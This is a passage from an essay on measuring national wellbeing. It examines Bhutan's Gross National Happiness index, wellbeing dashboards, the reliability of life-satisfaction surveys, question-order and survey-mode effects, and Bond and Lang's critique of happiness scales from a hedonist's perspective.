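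### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) index is far better documented than Gross National Well-being. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies, a research institute, ran a pilot survey of 350 people in 2006–07 and has since carried out four full surveys. The government has used the index to track progress and plan policy.

The index covers nine domains: living standards, health, education, psychological wellbeing, how people use their time, the quality of government, the strength of communities, culture, and the environment. These contain 33 indicators in all. The calculation uses the Alkire-Foster method, named after the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who developed it for measuring poverty with many indicators. It works as follows:

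1. Each indicator has a cut-off for sufficiency. A person either reaches it or doesn't, and how far above or below it they are makes no difference.
2. Each person's score is the total weight of the indicators on which they have sufficiency. All nine domains have the same weight, but indicators within a domain can have different weights.
3. People with scores of at least 77% count as "deeply happy", and those from 66% up to 77% as "extensively happy". Both groups count as happy.
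4. People from 50% up to 66% are "narrowly happy" and those below 50% are "unhappy". Both groups count as "not-yet-happy".

The index itself is then

GNH = *H*ₕ + *H*ₙ × *A*

where *H*ₕ is the share of people who are happy, *H*ₙ is the share who are not yet happy, and *A* is the average score of those who are not yet happy. This is the same as counting every happy person as 1, counting everyone else at their own score, and taking the average.

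To see what this does, suppose each domain had only one indicator and the country had four people.

| Person | Sufficient domains | Score | Value in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pema | 8 of 9 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Sonam | 6 of 9 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Dawa | 5 of 9 | 55.6% | 0.556 |
| Tashi | 3 of 9 | 33.3% | 0.333 |

Half of them are happy, and the other two have an average score of 0.444, so the index is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.444 = 0.722. Suppose the government can help one person reach sufficiency in one more domain. If it helps Tashi, who is the worst off, the index rises to 0.75. If it helps Dawa, who would then cross the 66% line, the index rises to 0.833, an increase four times as large. Helping Pema would not change the index.

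In a hedonic total, each improvement would count according to how much better it made the person feel, so Dawa's might count no more than Tashi's. The Alkire-Foster method usefully directs attention to people below the line, but it gives a government that wants a higher score an incentive to start with those just below it.

### What the 2022 results show

For the latest survey, interviewers spoke to 11,052 people aged 15 or over, for about an hour and a half each. According to the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *Launch of the 2022 GNH Index Results* (2023), 9.5% were deeply happy, 38.6% extensively happy, 45.5% narrowly happy and 6.4% unhappy. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators for GNH Index & GNH of Business Assessment* shows the calculation:

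0.4808 + 0.5192 × 0.5789 = 0.781

The index was 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies plans its next survey for 2027.

About half of the index's increase since 2015 comes from people crossing the 66% line. The index rose by 2.5 points out of 100, while the average score of the whole population, calculated from the published figures for the four groups, rose by 1.2 percentage points, from about 63.8% to 65.0%. People's conditions improved, but the index makes the improvement look larger than the average score does.

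The overall score rose mainly because housing, income, schooling, services and literacy improved. Positive emotions also increased, but mental health got worse and people had fewer healthy days, which the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies attributes to the pandemic. Hedonists need to know whether the increase in positive emotions outweighed the decline in mental health, and the overall score doesn't show whether it did.

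Two of the 33 indicators, positive emotions and negative emotions, are directly about feelings. They share the psychological wellbeing domain with life satisfaction and spirituality, so together they make up less than a ninth of the total weight. The positive emotions are calmness, compassion, forgiveness, contentment and generosity, and the negative ones are anger, fear, worry, selfishness and jealousy. A hedonist would leave out some of these, such as generosity and selfishness, which are closer to virtues and vices than to clearly pleasant or unpleasant feelings like calmness and worry. The health domain adds some evidence about feelings through a standard mental health questionnaire with items on enjoyment, strain and depression.

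Someone could fall short on every indicator of psychological wellbeing and health, have sufficiency in everything else, and score seven ninths, or 77.8%, which the index would classify as deeply happy. This person would be dissatisfied with life, have too few positive emotions and too many negative ones, and be in poor physical and mental health. Few real people are likely to have exactly this combination, but it shows how little the label depends on feeling. A cheerful, healthy person who falls short in education, culture, governance and living standards would score 55.6% and count as not yet happy.

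People have already misread the index's labels. Asia News Network (2023) reported that 93.6% of Bhutanese "report feeling happy", but that figure covers everyone outside the "unhappy" group, including the 45.5% classed as not yet happy. Achim Steiner, then head of the UN Development Programme, correctly describes the 93.6% as people with sufficiency in at least half of the conditions in his foreword to the full results, *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023). Those conditions include schooling, clean water and household income, and having enough of them is not the same as reporting a feeling.

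In the index, 59% of the richest fifth of the population were happy, twice the share of the poorest fifth. Despite this gap, the Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies concludes that the results challenge the assumption of a strong link between income and happiness, because 41% of the richest fifth were not yet happy and 29.2% of the poorest fifth were happy. Some of the gap is built into the index, since household income, assets and housing are three of its indicators.

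The surveys also leave out people who no longer live in Bhutan. Before the country became a democracy in 2008, its government expelled more than 100,000 people of Nepalese origin, about a sixth of the population. An average over the remaining residents would not include the suffering of the people expelled, and critics have called Gross National Happiness propaganda that distracts from the expulsions.

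### Dashboards without a total

Some governments avoid the problem of weights by publishing the indicators separately. The UK's Office for National Statistics updates 59 measures of national wellbeing every year and seven headline measures every quarter. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), released in September, found no consistent direction across the headline measures. GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen. Fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. About one person in four trusted the government, the same as before. But people's ratings of their own health had worsened, and a larger share of young people were not in work, education or training.

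Readers of this dashboard can see what improved and what worsened, and decide how much each change matters. But two readers can reach opposite conclusions about whether the country is better off. The headline figure for life satisfaction also covers only people with low scores, so it would not show an improvement among people who were already fairly satisfied.

In May 2026, the UN expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators for all countries, after UN member states had asked for a limited set to complement GDP. Five indicators cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover current wellbeing, six cover equity and inclusion, and six cover sustainability. One is life satisfaction, which the group would measure with Gallup's ladder question. Another is the share of people who felt lonely for "a lot of the day yesterday", which is the only indicator of how people felt on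 a particular day. The dashboard has no measure of enjoyment, worry or pain.

The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recognises that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. It also thinks GDP has been so influential partly because it is one number. The group therefore recommended developing a few headline figures. Its members could not agree on one, so the report describes two options.

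The first option is average household income, adjusted for inequality. Suppose statisticians multiply income by (1 − *G*)/(1 − 0.4), where *G* is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has everything. A country with an average income of $25,000 and a Gini index of 0.5 then gets an adjusted figure of about $20,800. A country with an average income of $20,000 and a Gini index of 0.3 gets about $23,300, so it now ranks higher. The report does not specify which measure of inequality to use, and a different one could change the order again.

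The second option starts from the adjusted income and reduces it when a country does badly on health, the environment or other parts of life. This requires a weight for each item. The group thinks existing research provides a reasonable weight for life expectancy, but not yet for some other items.

A hedonist would learn little about how people feel from either option. Another problem with a total of all 31 indicators is that it would combine figures from different years. At the start of 2026, the latest international data on healthy life expectancy were from 2021 and those on air pollution in cities were from 2019, while the biodiversity series ended in 2014.

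### The reply that welfare is more than feeling

Supporters of composite indices can reply that they never meant to measure pleasure and suffering. In another foreword to the Bhutanese results, Foster praises the index for allowing people to flourish in different ways. A person needs sufficiency in only about two thirds of the weighted indicators, so someone who doesn't meditate or go to festivals can still count as happy. One of the centre's examples is Karma Lhadon, a 70-year-old widow and farmer who has little money, can't read, and gets upset when monkeys and boars destroy her crops. She is healthy and spiritual, belongs to a lively community and is proud of her six children. With a score of 71%, she counts as extensively happy.

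An objective list theorist can agree with much of this. If knowledge and friendship are good for people in themselves, a measure of welfare should include them even when they bring no pleasure. It should also give the deceived businessman a lower score than the one whose family really loved him. A survey of feelings could not distinguish the two men, but a composite index could in principle do so if it measured the relationships themselves. Bhutan, however, assesses family life by asking people whether their relatives are caring and understanding, and the deceived man would have said yes.

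The indices don't fit objective list theories very well either. They count possible parts of a good life, such as knowledge and community, but also things that are valuable only for their effects. Bhutan's indicators include electricity, walking time to a health centre and household income. Hardly anyone thinks living near a clinic is good for a person apart from its effects on their health and peace of mind. An index that counts both health and distance to a clinic counts some of the same benefit twice, whichever theory of welfare is correct.

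Other items aren't about anyone's welfare. The expert group wants to recognise the planet's intrinsic value, the value it has whether or not it benefits anyone. A forest could have such value, as a painting can, without being good *for* itself. A government may have good reasons to protect the forest, but including it in a wellbeing score makes it harder to tell whether a higher score means anyone's life is going better.

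The group also holds that safety, inclusion and trust are partly properties of communities, and that a "simple aggregation of individual experiences" cannot capture them. Hedonic utilitarians can accept that trust exists between people rather than inside any one of them, but they think it matters only because of the experiences it leads to, such as less fear and more enjoyable company.

Hedonists still have good reasons to want many of these statistics. An average of people's feelings doesn't show what caused those feelings, so a government that wants to reduce suffering also needs to know about illness, violence and loneliness. In addition, some of the statistics, such as homicides and life expectancy, don't depend on how people use a scale from 0 to 10.

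The sustainability indicators may matter even more to hedonic utilitarians, who count the feelings of people who don't yet exist and can't be surveyed. If a country is using up its soil and water, its current happiness scores could stay high for years while the prospects of later generations get worse. A dashboard that lists natural resources separately from current wellbeing would show this depletion, but rising incomes could mask it in a single score.

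## Whether the same life gets the same answer twice

The ladder ranking and many composite indices depend on how people rate their own lives. These ratings would be of little use if they changed whenever someone was tired or it was raining. Researchers can test how stable the ratings are by asking the same people the same question twice within a period too short for their lives to change much.

### Asking again two weeks later

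In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) had 229 employed women from Travis County, Texas, come in on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. Each time, the women chose one of four answers to a life satisfaction question, from "not at all satisfied" to "very satisfied", and then used the Day Reconstruction Method to describe the day before. The table gives the correlation between the first and second answers, which would be 1 if the women had kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

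| Measure | Correlation after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.98 |
| Household income | 0.96 |
| Satisfaction with life at home | 0.74 |
| Positive feelings | 0.68 |
| Net affect | 0.64 |
| Negative feelings | 0.60 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.59 |
| U-index | 0.50 |

Life satisfaction was no more stable than net affect, even though net affect came from two different Wednesdays and the life satisfaction question was about the women's whole lives, which can't have changed much in two weeks. Krueger and Schkade's explanation is that people don't review their lives systematically when they hear the question, so the answer depends partly on what happens to come to mind.

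Later estimates are similar or a little higher. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study in which Lucas and two colleagues asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview. The two answers correlated at only 0.62. Hardly anyone's life changes in an hour, so most of the inconsistency must come from the way people arrive at a number. Both answers correlated equally well with what the same people had said in previous years, so neither was better. For another single-question scale, *How did the beginnings of the global COVID-19 pandemic affect mental well-being?* cites a correlation of 0.67 after six weeks.

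Researchers can also estimate reliability from panel studies, which interview the same people year after year. Lucas and a colleague first estimated it at about 0.67, but their method counted any short-lived change in satisfaction as error, even if something in the person's life had really changed. Their later paper, *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (2012), used satisfaction with particular parts of life to separate real temporary changes from error, and its estimates from four national panels were closer to 0.75.

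Answers are usually more stable when a survey asks several questions instead of one. One common scale averages people's agreement with five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". Krueger and Schkade list three studies in which scores from repeated surveys correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 over periods of up to two months, though two others found 0.64 and 0.50. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, the correlation was 0.66 after six years, and the whole scale was more stable than any of its five statements alone.

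Reports of feelings are harder to judge in this way because feelings themselves change. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* cites a correlation of 0.54 between answers given four to seven weeks apart on a scale that asks how often people have felt angry, worried, happy and sad. The inconsistency probably reflects both measurement error and real changes in how people felt.

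### What the correlation measures

In the usual model, a person's answer is *t* + *e*, where *t* is the answer they would give on average if we could ask them many times under the same conditions, and *e* is a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from *t*:

reliability = var(*t*) / (var(*t*) + var(*e*))

If errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large on average, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates this ratio. The estimate is too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it, and too low if their lives have changed in between.

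Reliability also depends on who is in the sample. The women in Texas all had jobs and lived in the same county, so their lives were probably more alike than those of a whole country's population. With smaller real differences between people, the same amount of error gives a lower correlation.

A high correlation doesn't show that the answers reflect how people feel. Krueger and Schkade checked whether net affect was stable because the women had spent both Wednesdays in similar ways. They predicted each woman's net affect from her activities, using the average rating all the women gave each activity. Similar activities accounted for only about 1% of the agreement between the two days. Almost all of it came from some women reporting better feelings than others whatever they were doing. Those women may be more cheerful or may just tend to choose higher numbers, and a retest can't distinguish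 between these explanations.

### Why random error matters less for a country

Suppose life satisfaction scores in a country have a standard deviation of 2 points, or a variance of 4. If reliability is 0.6, 2.4 of this variance comes from real differences between people and 1.6 from error. The standard deviation of the errors is √1.6, or about 1.3 points, so an individual answer will usually be within about 2.5 points of the person's *t*. If Nadia answers 7, her usual answer could be 5 or 9, so a single answer is a poor guide to how satisfied she is.

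A national average is much more precise. If *s* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of people in a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × *s* / √*n*

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error for the average score of 1,000 people is 1.96 × 2 / √1,000, or about 0.12 points. For 3,000 people, roughly the sample behind each country's score in the World Happiness Report, it is about 0.07.

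These margins already include random errors in people's answers, because those errors are part of the standard deviation of 2. If everyone answered with perfect reliability, the standard deviation would fall to √2.4, or about 1.55, and the margin for 1,000 people would fall from 0.12 to 0.10. Interviewing about 1,670 people instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin by the same amount.

The margin of error for the difference between two countries with 3,000 respondents each is √2 times the margin for one country, or about 0.10. Finland's lead of 0.224 over Iceland in the 2026 ranking is well outside that margin, but Iceland's lead of 0.001 over Denmark is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The real margins are somewhat larger, since polling companies don't draw simple random samples and have to weight the answers.

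Krueger and Schkade's data also show how averaging improves reliability. They calculated average net affect during each of 22 activities on both Wednesdays, and the two sets of averages correlated at 0.96. Commuting scored 2.19 and then 2.22, and work scored 2.07 and then 2.02. Shopping and errands changed the most, from 2.55 to 3.18. The same women took part both times, so we would expect somewhat less agreement between two separate samples.

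Errors don't cancel completely on a scale with fixed ends, because someone whose usual answer is 10 can only err downwards and someone whose usual answer is 0 can only err upwards. The averages for very satisfied and very dissatisfied groups will therefore be slightly too close to the middle.

### How error shrinks a correlation

Random error also makes wellbeing seem less closely related to other things than it really is. If two measures have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, and their errors are independent, then

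observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measures have a reliability of 0.6, measurement error will reduce the observed correlation to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, an effect called attenuation.

The correction matters when judging whether life satisfaction can stand in for feelings. In the Texan sample, life satisfaction and net affect correlated at 0.31. Dividing by √(0.59 × 0.64) raises this to about 0.50, but the two are still clearly different. Income also remains more strongly correlated with life satisfaction than with net affect after correction. The first correlation rises from 0.21 to 0.28 and the second from 0.12 to 0.15.

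Krueger and Schkade recommend treating corrected figures as rules of thumb. The correction formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people in a good mood give overly positive answers to both questions, the observed correlation could be too high instead of too low.

Unreliable answers are less of a problem for economists who use life satisfaction to compare policies. They usually estimate how many points of satisfaction go with, say, an extra $1,000 of income. Random errors in the satisfaction scores make that estimate less precise but don't make it systematically smaller, though errors in reported income do.

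### Errors that everyone shares

If everybody answered one point higher the second time, the retest correlation would be 1, even though the average had risen by a point for no reason. The correlation therefore can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. Larger samples don't help either. With a million respondents, the margin of error would be only 0.004, but if something in the questionnaire lowered every answer by 0.6, the average would still be 0.6 too low.

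A constant error of this kind does not affect comparisons over time, because it cancels when one year's average is subtracted from another's. But the error may change unnoticed between surveys and distort those comparisons.

The Gallup poll that Kahneman and Deaton used in their study of income began in January 2008, just before the financial crisis. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton (2012) analysed about a million interviews from the poll's first three years. In that time unemployment rose from 4.8% to over 10%, and the stock market fell to 40% of its peak before recovering much of the loss.

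The ladder scores did not fit these events. By the spring of 2009 Americans seemed to have more than recovered, although unemployment was still rising. The largest change in the period was a sudden improvement on 6 April 2009. Based on the usual relationship between income and ladder scores, GDP per person would have had to more than double to produce it. The main news that day, which included an earthquake in Italy, the US defence budget and a country music award, does not seem to explain the improvement.

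The explanation was the order of the questions. Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup began its interviews with questions about politics and asked the ladder question straight afterwards. When the scores moved as the political questions changed, Gallup ran an experiment. From 6 January to 5 April 2009, it asked a random half of respondents the political questions first and the other half the ladder question first. Those asked about politics first placed themselves about 0.6 steps lower on average. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, when Gallup left out the political questions for everyone, the difference between the two groups was only 0.15 steps.

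On 6 April, Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question: "Now thinking about your personal life, are you satisfied with your personal life today?" The gap between the two groups' scores fell to less than 0.1, which produced the previously unexplained improvement. In August, Gallup dropped a question about whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country but kept one about approval of the president. After that, the two groups' scores were indistinguishable.

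### Larger than a financial crisis

Deaton compared the 0.6-step drop with the effect of losing a job. Unemployed people placed themselves about 0.8 steps lower than full-time employees with similar incomes and personal characteristics. Asking everyone about politics therefore lowered the average as much as if three quarters of the population had become unemployed.

The crisis itself had a much smaller lasting effect. Deaton considered a rise of five percentage points in unemployment and a fall of 5% in income, which were the largest changes consistent with the data. Each unit of log income went with about 0.41 steps on the ladder, so the expected fall was roughly

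0.05 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.06

After correcting for the political questions, Deaton found that the average fell by 0.08, from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010. It had dropped further in between and then recovered, following the stock market closely. The effect of the political questions was about ten times as large as the expected effect of the crisis.

The correction was difficult because everyone surveyed in 2008 had been asked about politics first. Deaton estimated what their ladder scores would have been from their answers about their standard of living later in the survey. But the political questions had affected those answers too. People who were asked about politics were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living, even though about 16 other questions came in between. After Deaton also adjusted for this, Americans had still not fully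 recovered by the end of 2010. Gallup also revised its 2008 ladder scores upwards, but said the changes were slight and the general pattern remained the same.

The political questions affected answers about feelings less. They had no significant effect on how many people reported smiling, enjoyment or happiness the day before. They increased the share reporting stress by 1.7 percentage points, and the shares reporting anger and worry by 0.6 points each. This is encouraging for hedonic measures of wellbeing, but the emotion questions also came later in the interview, so their distance from the political questions may explain the smaller effects as much as their subject does.

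Deaton and Stone (2016) later found, in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, that asking people about the direction of the country lowered their ladder scores only if they disapproved of that direction. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to younger ones. A change in question order can therefore create a false difference between groups as well as a false trend.

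Deaton concluded that wellbeing averages are not yet good for tracking the economy, because emotions responded more to Valentine's Day than to a doubling of unemployment.

A hedonist can accept the data without accepting all of this criticism. If people do enjoy Valentine's Day more than an ordinary day, a record of feelings should show it. And a large loss for one person in twenty should have a small effect on the average, because the other nineteen count equally. But researchers may be unable to detect such a loss. A fall of 0.06 is half the margin of error for a sample of 1,000, and a minor change to the questionnaire can hide it.

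### Weather and passing moods

Psychologists including Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack had warned about this kind of problem long before the Gallup experiment. They argued that people make up an answer to the life satisfaction question on the spot, from whatever they are thinking or feeling.

In 1983 Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people to write about good or bad events in their lives, and then asked about their life satisfaction as if for an unrelated study. People who had written about good events reported much higher satisfaction. People called on days with pleasant weather also reported higher satisfaction than people called on days with unpleasant weather. The difference disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the cause of the mood, which suggested that people had been using their mood as evidence about their lives. In other experiments, people reported higher life satisfaction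 when their football team had won or when they filled in the questionnaire in a pleasant room.

These studies became famous, but Lucas gives two reasons to doubt them. The first is that they were small. A review of the mood experiments found an average of only 11 people per group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The reported effects were also too large to be plausible. Suppose writing about a sad event lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. The writing task should then lower life satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. The published effects were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the usual effect of such tasks on mood itself.

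Yap and colleagues later repeated the mood experiments nine times, with samples five to ten times as large. Most of the effects were not statistically significant, and the average was around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. Lucas and Lawless found no evidence among nearly a million Americans that the weather at the time of the interview affected life satisfaction. Eid and Diener found that people's moods varied a good deal over three months, while their life satisfaction stayed much the same. In Deaton's Gallup data, people reported feeling better at weekends, but the average ladder score was practically the same every day of the week.

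Lucas worked on some of these studies, but the weather result comes from a very large sample and the Gallup data are consistent with it. The old claim that sunshine noticeably changes national life satisfaction is probably wrong. Mood may still have a small effect. On a scale with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations is 0.3 points. Such effects would mostly cancel out in a national sample, unless something put much of the country in a good or bad mood at once.

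### What is left of question order

Early experiments on question order had a similar history. In one from 1988, Strack and colleagues asked people about their dating lives immediately before or after asking about life satisfaction. The two answers were much more closely related when the dating question came first. Schimmack and Oishi failed to reproduce such large differences, and when they combined the results of other studies, most of the effects were small. They argued that reminding people of their health or relationships adds little because people already think about these whenever they judge their lives. They also argued that mentioning something people don't usually consider, such as public transport, has little effect because people see no reason to consider it just because an interviewer brought it up.

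This reasoning doesn't explain the Gallup result very well. Most people would probably consider national politics more like public transport than health, yet mentioning it changed ladder ratings by 0.6 steps in a large randomised experiment. Lucas accepts this as a real exception that no one yet understands, and stresses that a single buffer question nearly eliminated the effect.

Some survey questions may improve people's answers to later ones. In *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction*, students who first rated their satisfaction with separate parts of life gave higher and more consistent ratings of life as a whole. The researchers regard these ratings as more reliable. But if one country's survey puts those questions first and another's doesn't, the difference between their average ratings will include the effect of question order.

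The theme of a whole survey can also affect how people rate their lives. Wavrock, Schellenberg and Boulet (2023), in *Survey framing and mode effects in life satisfaction responses*, compared Canada's General Social Survey, whose theme has varied by year, with the country's health survey. Every theme had a significant effect on life satisfaction scores, and these effects explained much of the change in the average from year to year. The published series therefore reflects what else the interviewers asked as well as how Canadians' lives were going.

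The OECD advises statistical offices in its current guidelines to put wellbeing questions near the start of the interview, immediately after the screening questions if possible, and never straight after questions about subjects such as income, politics, unemployment or discrimination. It also provides a short introduction for interviewers to read out first, which works as a buffer.

### Interviewers, telephones and web forms

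People also give different answers depending on how they are asked. According to the OECD, average scores are higher by telephone than face to face, and lower on the web than in either kind of interview, though some studies find that the web difference is small or not significant. This is probably partly because people find it easier to admit on a form than to a stranger that their lives are going badly.

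Many statistical offices have moved to web surveys to save money, and the pandemic sped up the change. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, the move away from face-to-face interviews left a visible break in the official figures. Verlet and Callens (2025), in *Modes and Measurement of Subjective Well-Being in Flanders*, report that average life satisfaction was consistently 7.6 in face-to-face surveys from 2008 to 2018. In 2021 Statistics Flanders switched to a questionnaire that people filled in themselves, online or on paper, and the average was stable at 7.3 across six surveys through 2024.

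This drop of 0.3 points is larger than Finland's lead over Iceland, and about four times the lasting fall that Deaton found after the financial crisis. Scores were flat before and after it, which suggests that the new method caused most of the change, since a real decline would probably have been more gradual. But the pandemic came in the same gap, so it could also have contributed. Statistics Flanders could have separated the two explanations by using each method on a random half of the same sample for a year. The OECD recommends parallel samples like this when a statistical office changes its questions.

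Adding 0.3 to every score since 2021 would make the averages match, but it would assume that nothing had really changed and that the new method affected everyone equally. If elderly people are more reluctant than young people to tell an interviewer that they are unhappy, a switch to the web will lower their scores more, and they will seem to have become less satisfied relative to the young.

International rankings have the same problem. When Gallup interviews people by telephone in one country and in person in another, part of the gap between the two countries' scores may come from the difference in method.

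### People who don't answer

Even perfectly worded questions can't record the lives of people who refuse to take part. If the people who respond to a survey have a higher average than those who don't, the published figure is too high by

share who don't respond × (average of respondents − average of non-respondents)

Suppose 60% of people respond, and the others would have scored half a point lower. The published average is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points too high. If the response rate later falls to 40%, the error grows to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. Measured satisfaction will then rise by 0.1 points even if nobody's life has changed, which is again more than the lasting effect of the financial crisis.

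Statisticians try to correct for non-response with weights. If too few young men answer, each one who does can count for more. This works if the young men who answered are as satisfied as the ones who didn't. It doesn't help if people refuse because they are depressed or exhausted, since statisticians have no official count of depressed people to base the weights on. They usually don't know the size or even the direction of the error.

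The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has taken its wellbeing figures from the Annual Population Survey since 2011. In October 2024, these figures and others from the survey lost their status as accredited official statistics because of problems with response rates, sample sizes and weighting. The ONS stopped publishing wellbeing figures for local areas, where samples had become too small, but planned to continue publishing national and regional ones.

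The ONS still publishes national figures. Its *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), released in June, put the share of adults with low life satisfaction at 4.9% for the last three months of 2025, unchanged from a year earlier. The ONS had intended the pause in local figures to be temporary, but in February 2026 it announced that it would keep running the Annual Population Survey with fewer resources so that it could put more into a household spending survey used in its economic statistics (ONS, 2026).

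## Whether the steps on the scale are equal

Even if everyone answered with perfect consistency, averages could put two groups in the wrong order. Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while half of group B answer 2 and the other half 9. B has the higher average, 5.5 to A's 5. But suppose people's true wellbeing is the square root of the number they report. Then everyone in A has a wellbeing of √5, or about 2.24, while B's average is (√2 + √9) / 2, or about 2.21, so A is ahead.

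In this example, everyone answered honestly and used the scale in the same way, but the steps are unequal. Going from 0 to 1 takes six times as much extra wellbeing as going from 9 to 10. Averaging the answers gives average wellbeing only if the scale is linear, meaning that all its steps are equal.

Half of B are worse off than A by the distance from 2 to 5, and the other half are better off by the distance from 5 to 9. With equal steps these distances are 3 and 4, so B leads. With the square root they are 0.82 and 0.76, so A leads. In general, if Δₖ is the size of the step from *k* to *k* + 1, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of the two groups who answer above *k*, then

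B's average − A's average = Σₖ Δₖ(*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ)

If the share of people answering above each step is at least as large in B as in A, then A's average cannot be higher than B's, whatever the sizes of the steps. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. In this example neither group dominates the other, because everyone in A answers above 2, compared with half of B, but nobody in A answers above 5, compared with half of B.

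Comparing medians would avoid the problem of unequal steps, since stretching the steps doesn't change which answer is in the middle. But a median doesn't reflect how badly off the people at the bottom are, so it is no use for calculating total hedonic welfare.

### Bond and Lang's argument

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang turned this problem into a general challenge to happiness research. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" almost never reveal which of two groups is happier on average. Their argument goes like this:

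1. Happiness varies continuously, so each answer covers a range. People say "very happy" when their happiness is above some threshold.
2. Suppose everyone uses the same thresholds. Researchers usually also assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, then work out which average and spread would produce the answers.
3. If one curve is wider than the other, the group with the wider curve has more people at both extremes. Neither group dominates the other.
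4. Stretching one end of the happiness scale can then reverse the order of the averages.
5. The stretched scale fits the answers just as well, because it keeps everybody in the same order and on the same side of each threshold.
6. The averages are safe only if the two spreads are exactly equal, which no sample could establish.

Bond and Lang's 2016 draft includes an example in which group B looks happier.

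| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, bell curves that fit these answers have averages of 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, and standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.68. Now replace each person's happiness *h* with −e^(−*ch*), where *c* is a positive number. This keeps everyone in order but stretches the differences among unhappy people and shrinks those among happy people. For a group with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

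−exp(−*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

B's larger σ now lowers its average. The two averages are equal when *c* = 2(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.68² − 0.59²), or about 1.75, and A's is higher when *c* is above that. At 1.75, happiness would be slightly less lopsided than incomes in the United States, and in the opposite direction, with a long tail of very unhappy people rather than very rich ones.

Researchers can rank two groups without assuming a bell curve, but only under severe conditions. The happier group must have nobody in the bottom category, the other group must have nobody in the top category, and the share of the happier group in the top category must be at least as large as the share of the other group in the middle.

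### Nine findings and what it takes to reverse them

In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) applied these tests to nine areas of happiness research. None met the conditions for a ranking that doesn't assume a bell curve, and they rejected equal spreads in every area where they had the data to test this. They then calculated how much they had to stretch one end of the scale to overturn the usual results. The table compares the resulting skew with that of American incomes and wealth.

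| Published finding | Where differences must be stretched | Skew needed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans did not get happier as their country got richer | Among the unhappy | Much less than incomes |
| Unemployment lowers national happiness more than inflation does | Among the happy | Much less than incomes |
| Married men are happier than men who never married | Among the happy | Less than incomes |
| Families who moved out of poor neighbourhoods became happier | Among the happy | Slightly less than incomes |
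| Married people who live with children are less happy than those who don't | Among the unhappy | About the same as wealth |
| People are less happy in years when they are disabled | Among the happy | Far more than wealth |
| American women became less happy relative to men | Among the unhappy | Far more than wealth |
| Married women are happier than women who never married | Among the unhappy | Extreme |

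The finding about neighbourhoods comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave housing vouchers to randomly chosen families. The usual estimate is that a percentage point of unemployment does 1.73 times as much harm as a percentage point of inflation, but the two are equally harmful if the steps at the happy end of the scale are somewhat larger than the others.

Bond and Lang also ranked 59 countries by happiness. Nigeria came first when they stretched differences among happy people enough to match the skew of American wealth, and last when they did the same among unhappy people. Uzbekistan stayed between second and eighth. The supposed U-shape of happiness over a lifetime, with a low point in middle age, also depended on the assumed distribution. Danish men's happiness roughly followed this shape when Bond and Lang assumed a bell curve, but rose steadily with age under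 one stretch and fell steadily under the other.

These reversals cannot all happen together, since some require stretching the scale at the happy end and others at the unhappy end. In their draft, Bond and Lang find the second more plausible. Their "Tolstoy assumption" is that unhappiness varies much more than happiness. If they are right, living with children may not make people less happy, and Americans may have become happier as they got richer. But the findings about moving house, disability and married men would stand, and unemployment would be about twice as harmful as inflation. So a good part of the literature depends on whether suffering has a wider range than pleasure, a question that also matters to hedonists for other reasons.

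### Differences hidden inside one answer

Bond and Lang also point out that even if the steps were equal, people who give the same answer wouldn't all feel the same. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that there could be "differences in intensity within the categories". Suppose "pretty happy" covers everything from 4 to 7 on some true scale. If everyone in one group is at 4.5 and everyone in another is at 6.5, the groups are two points apart but give identical answers.

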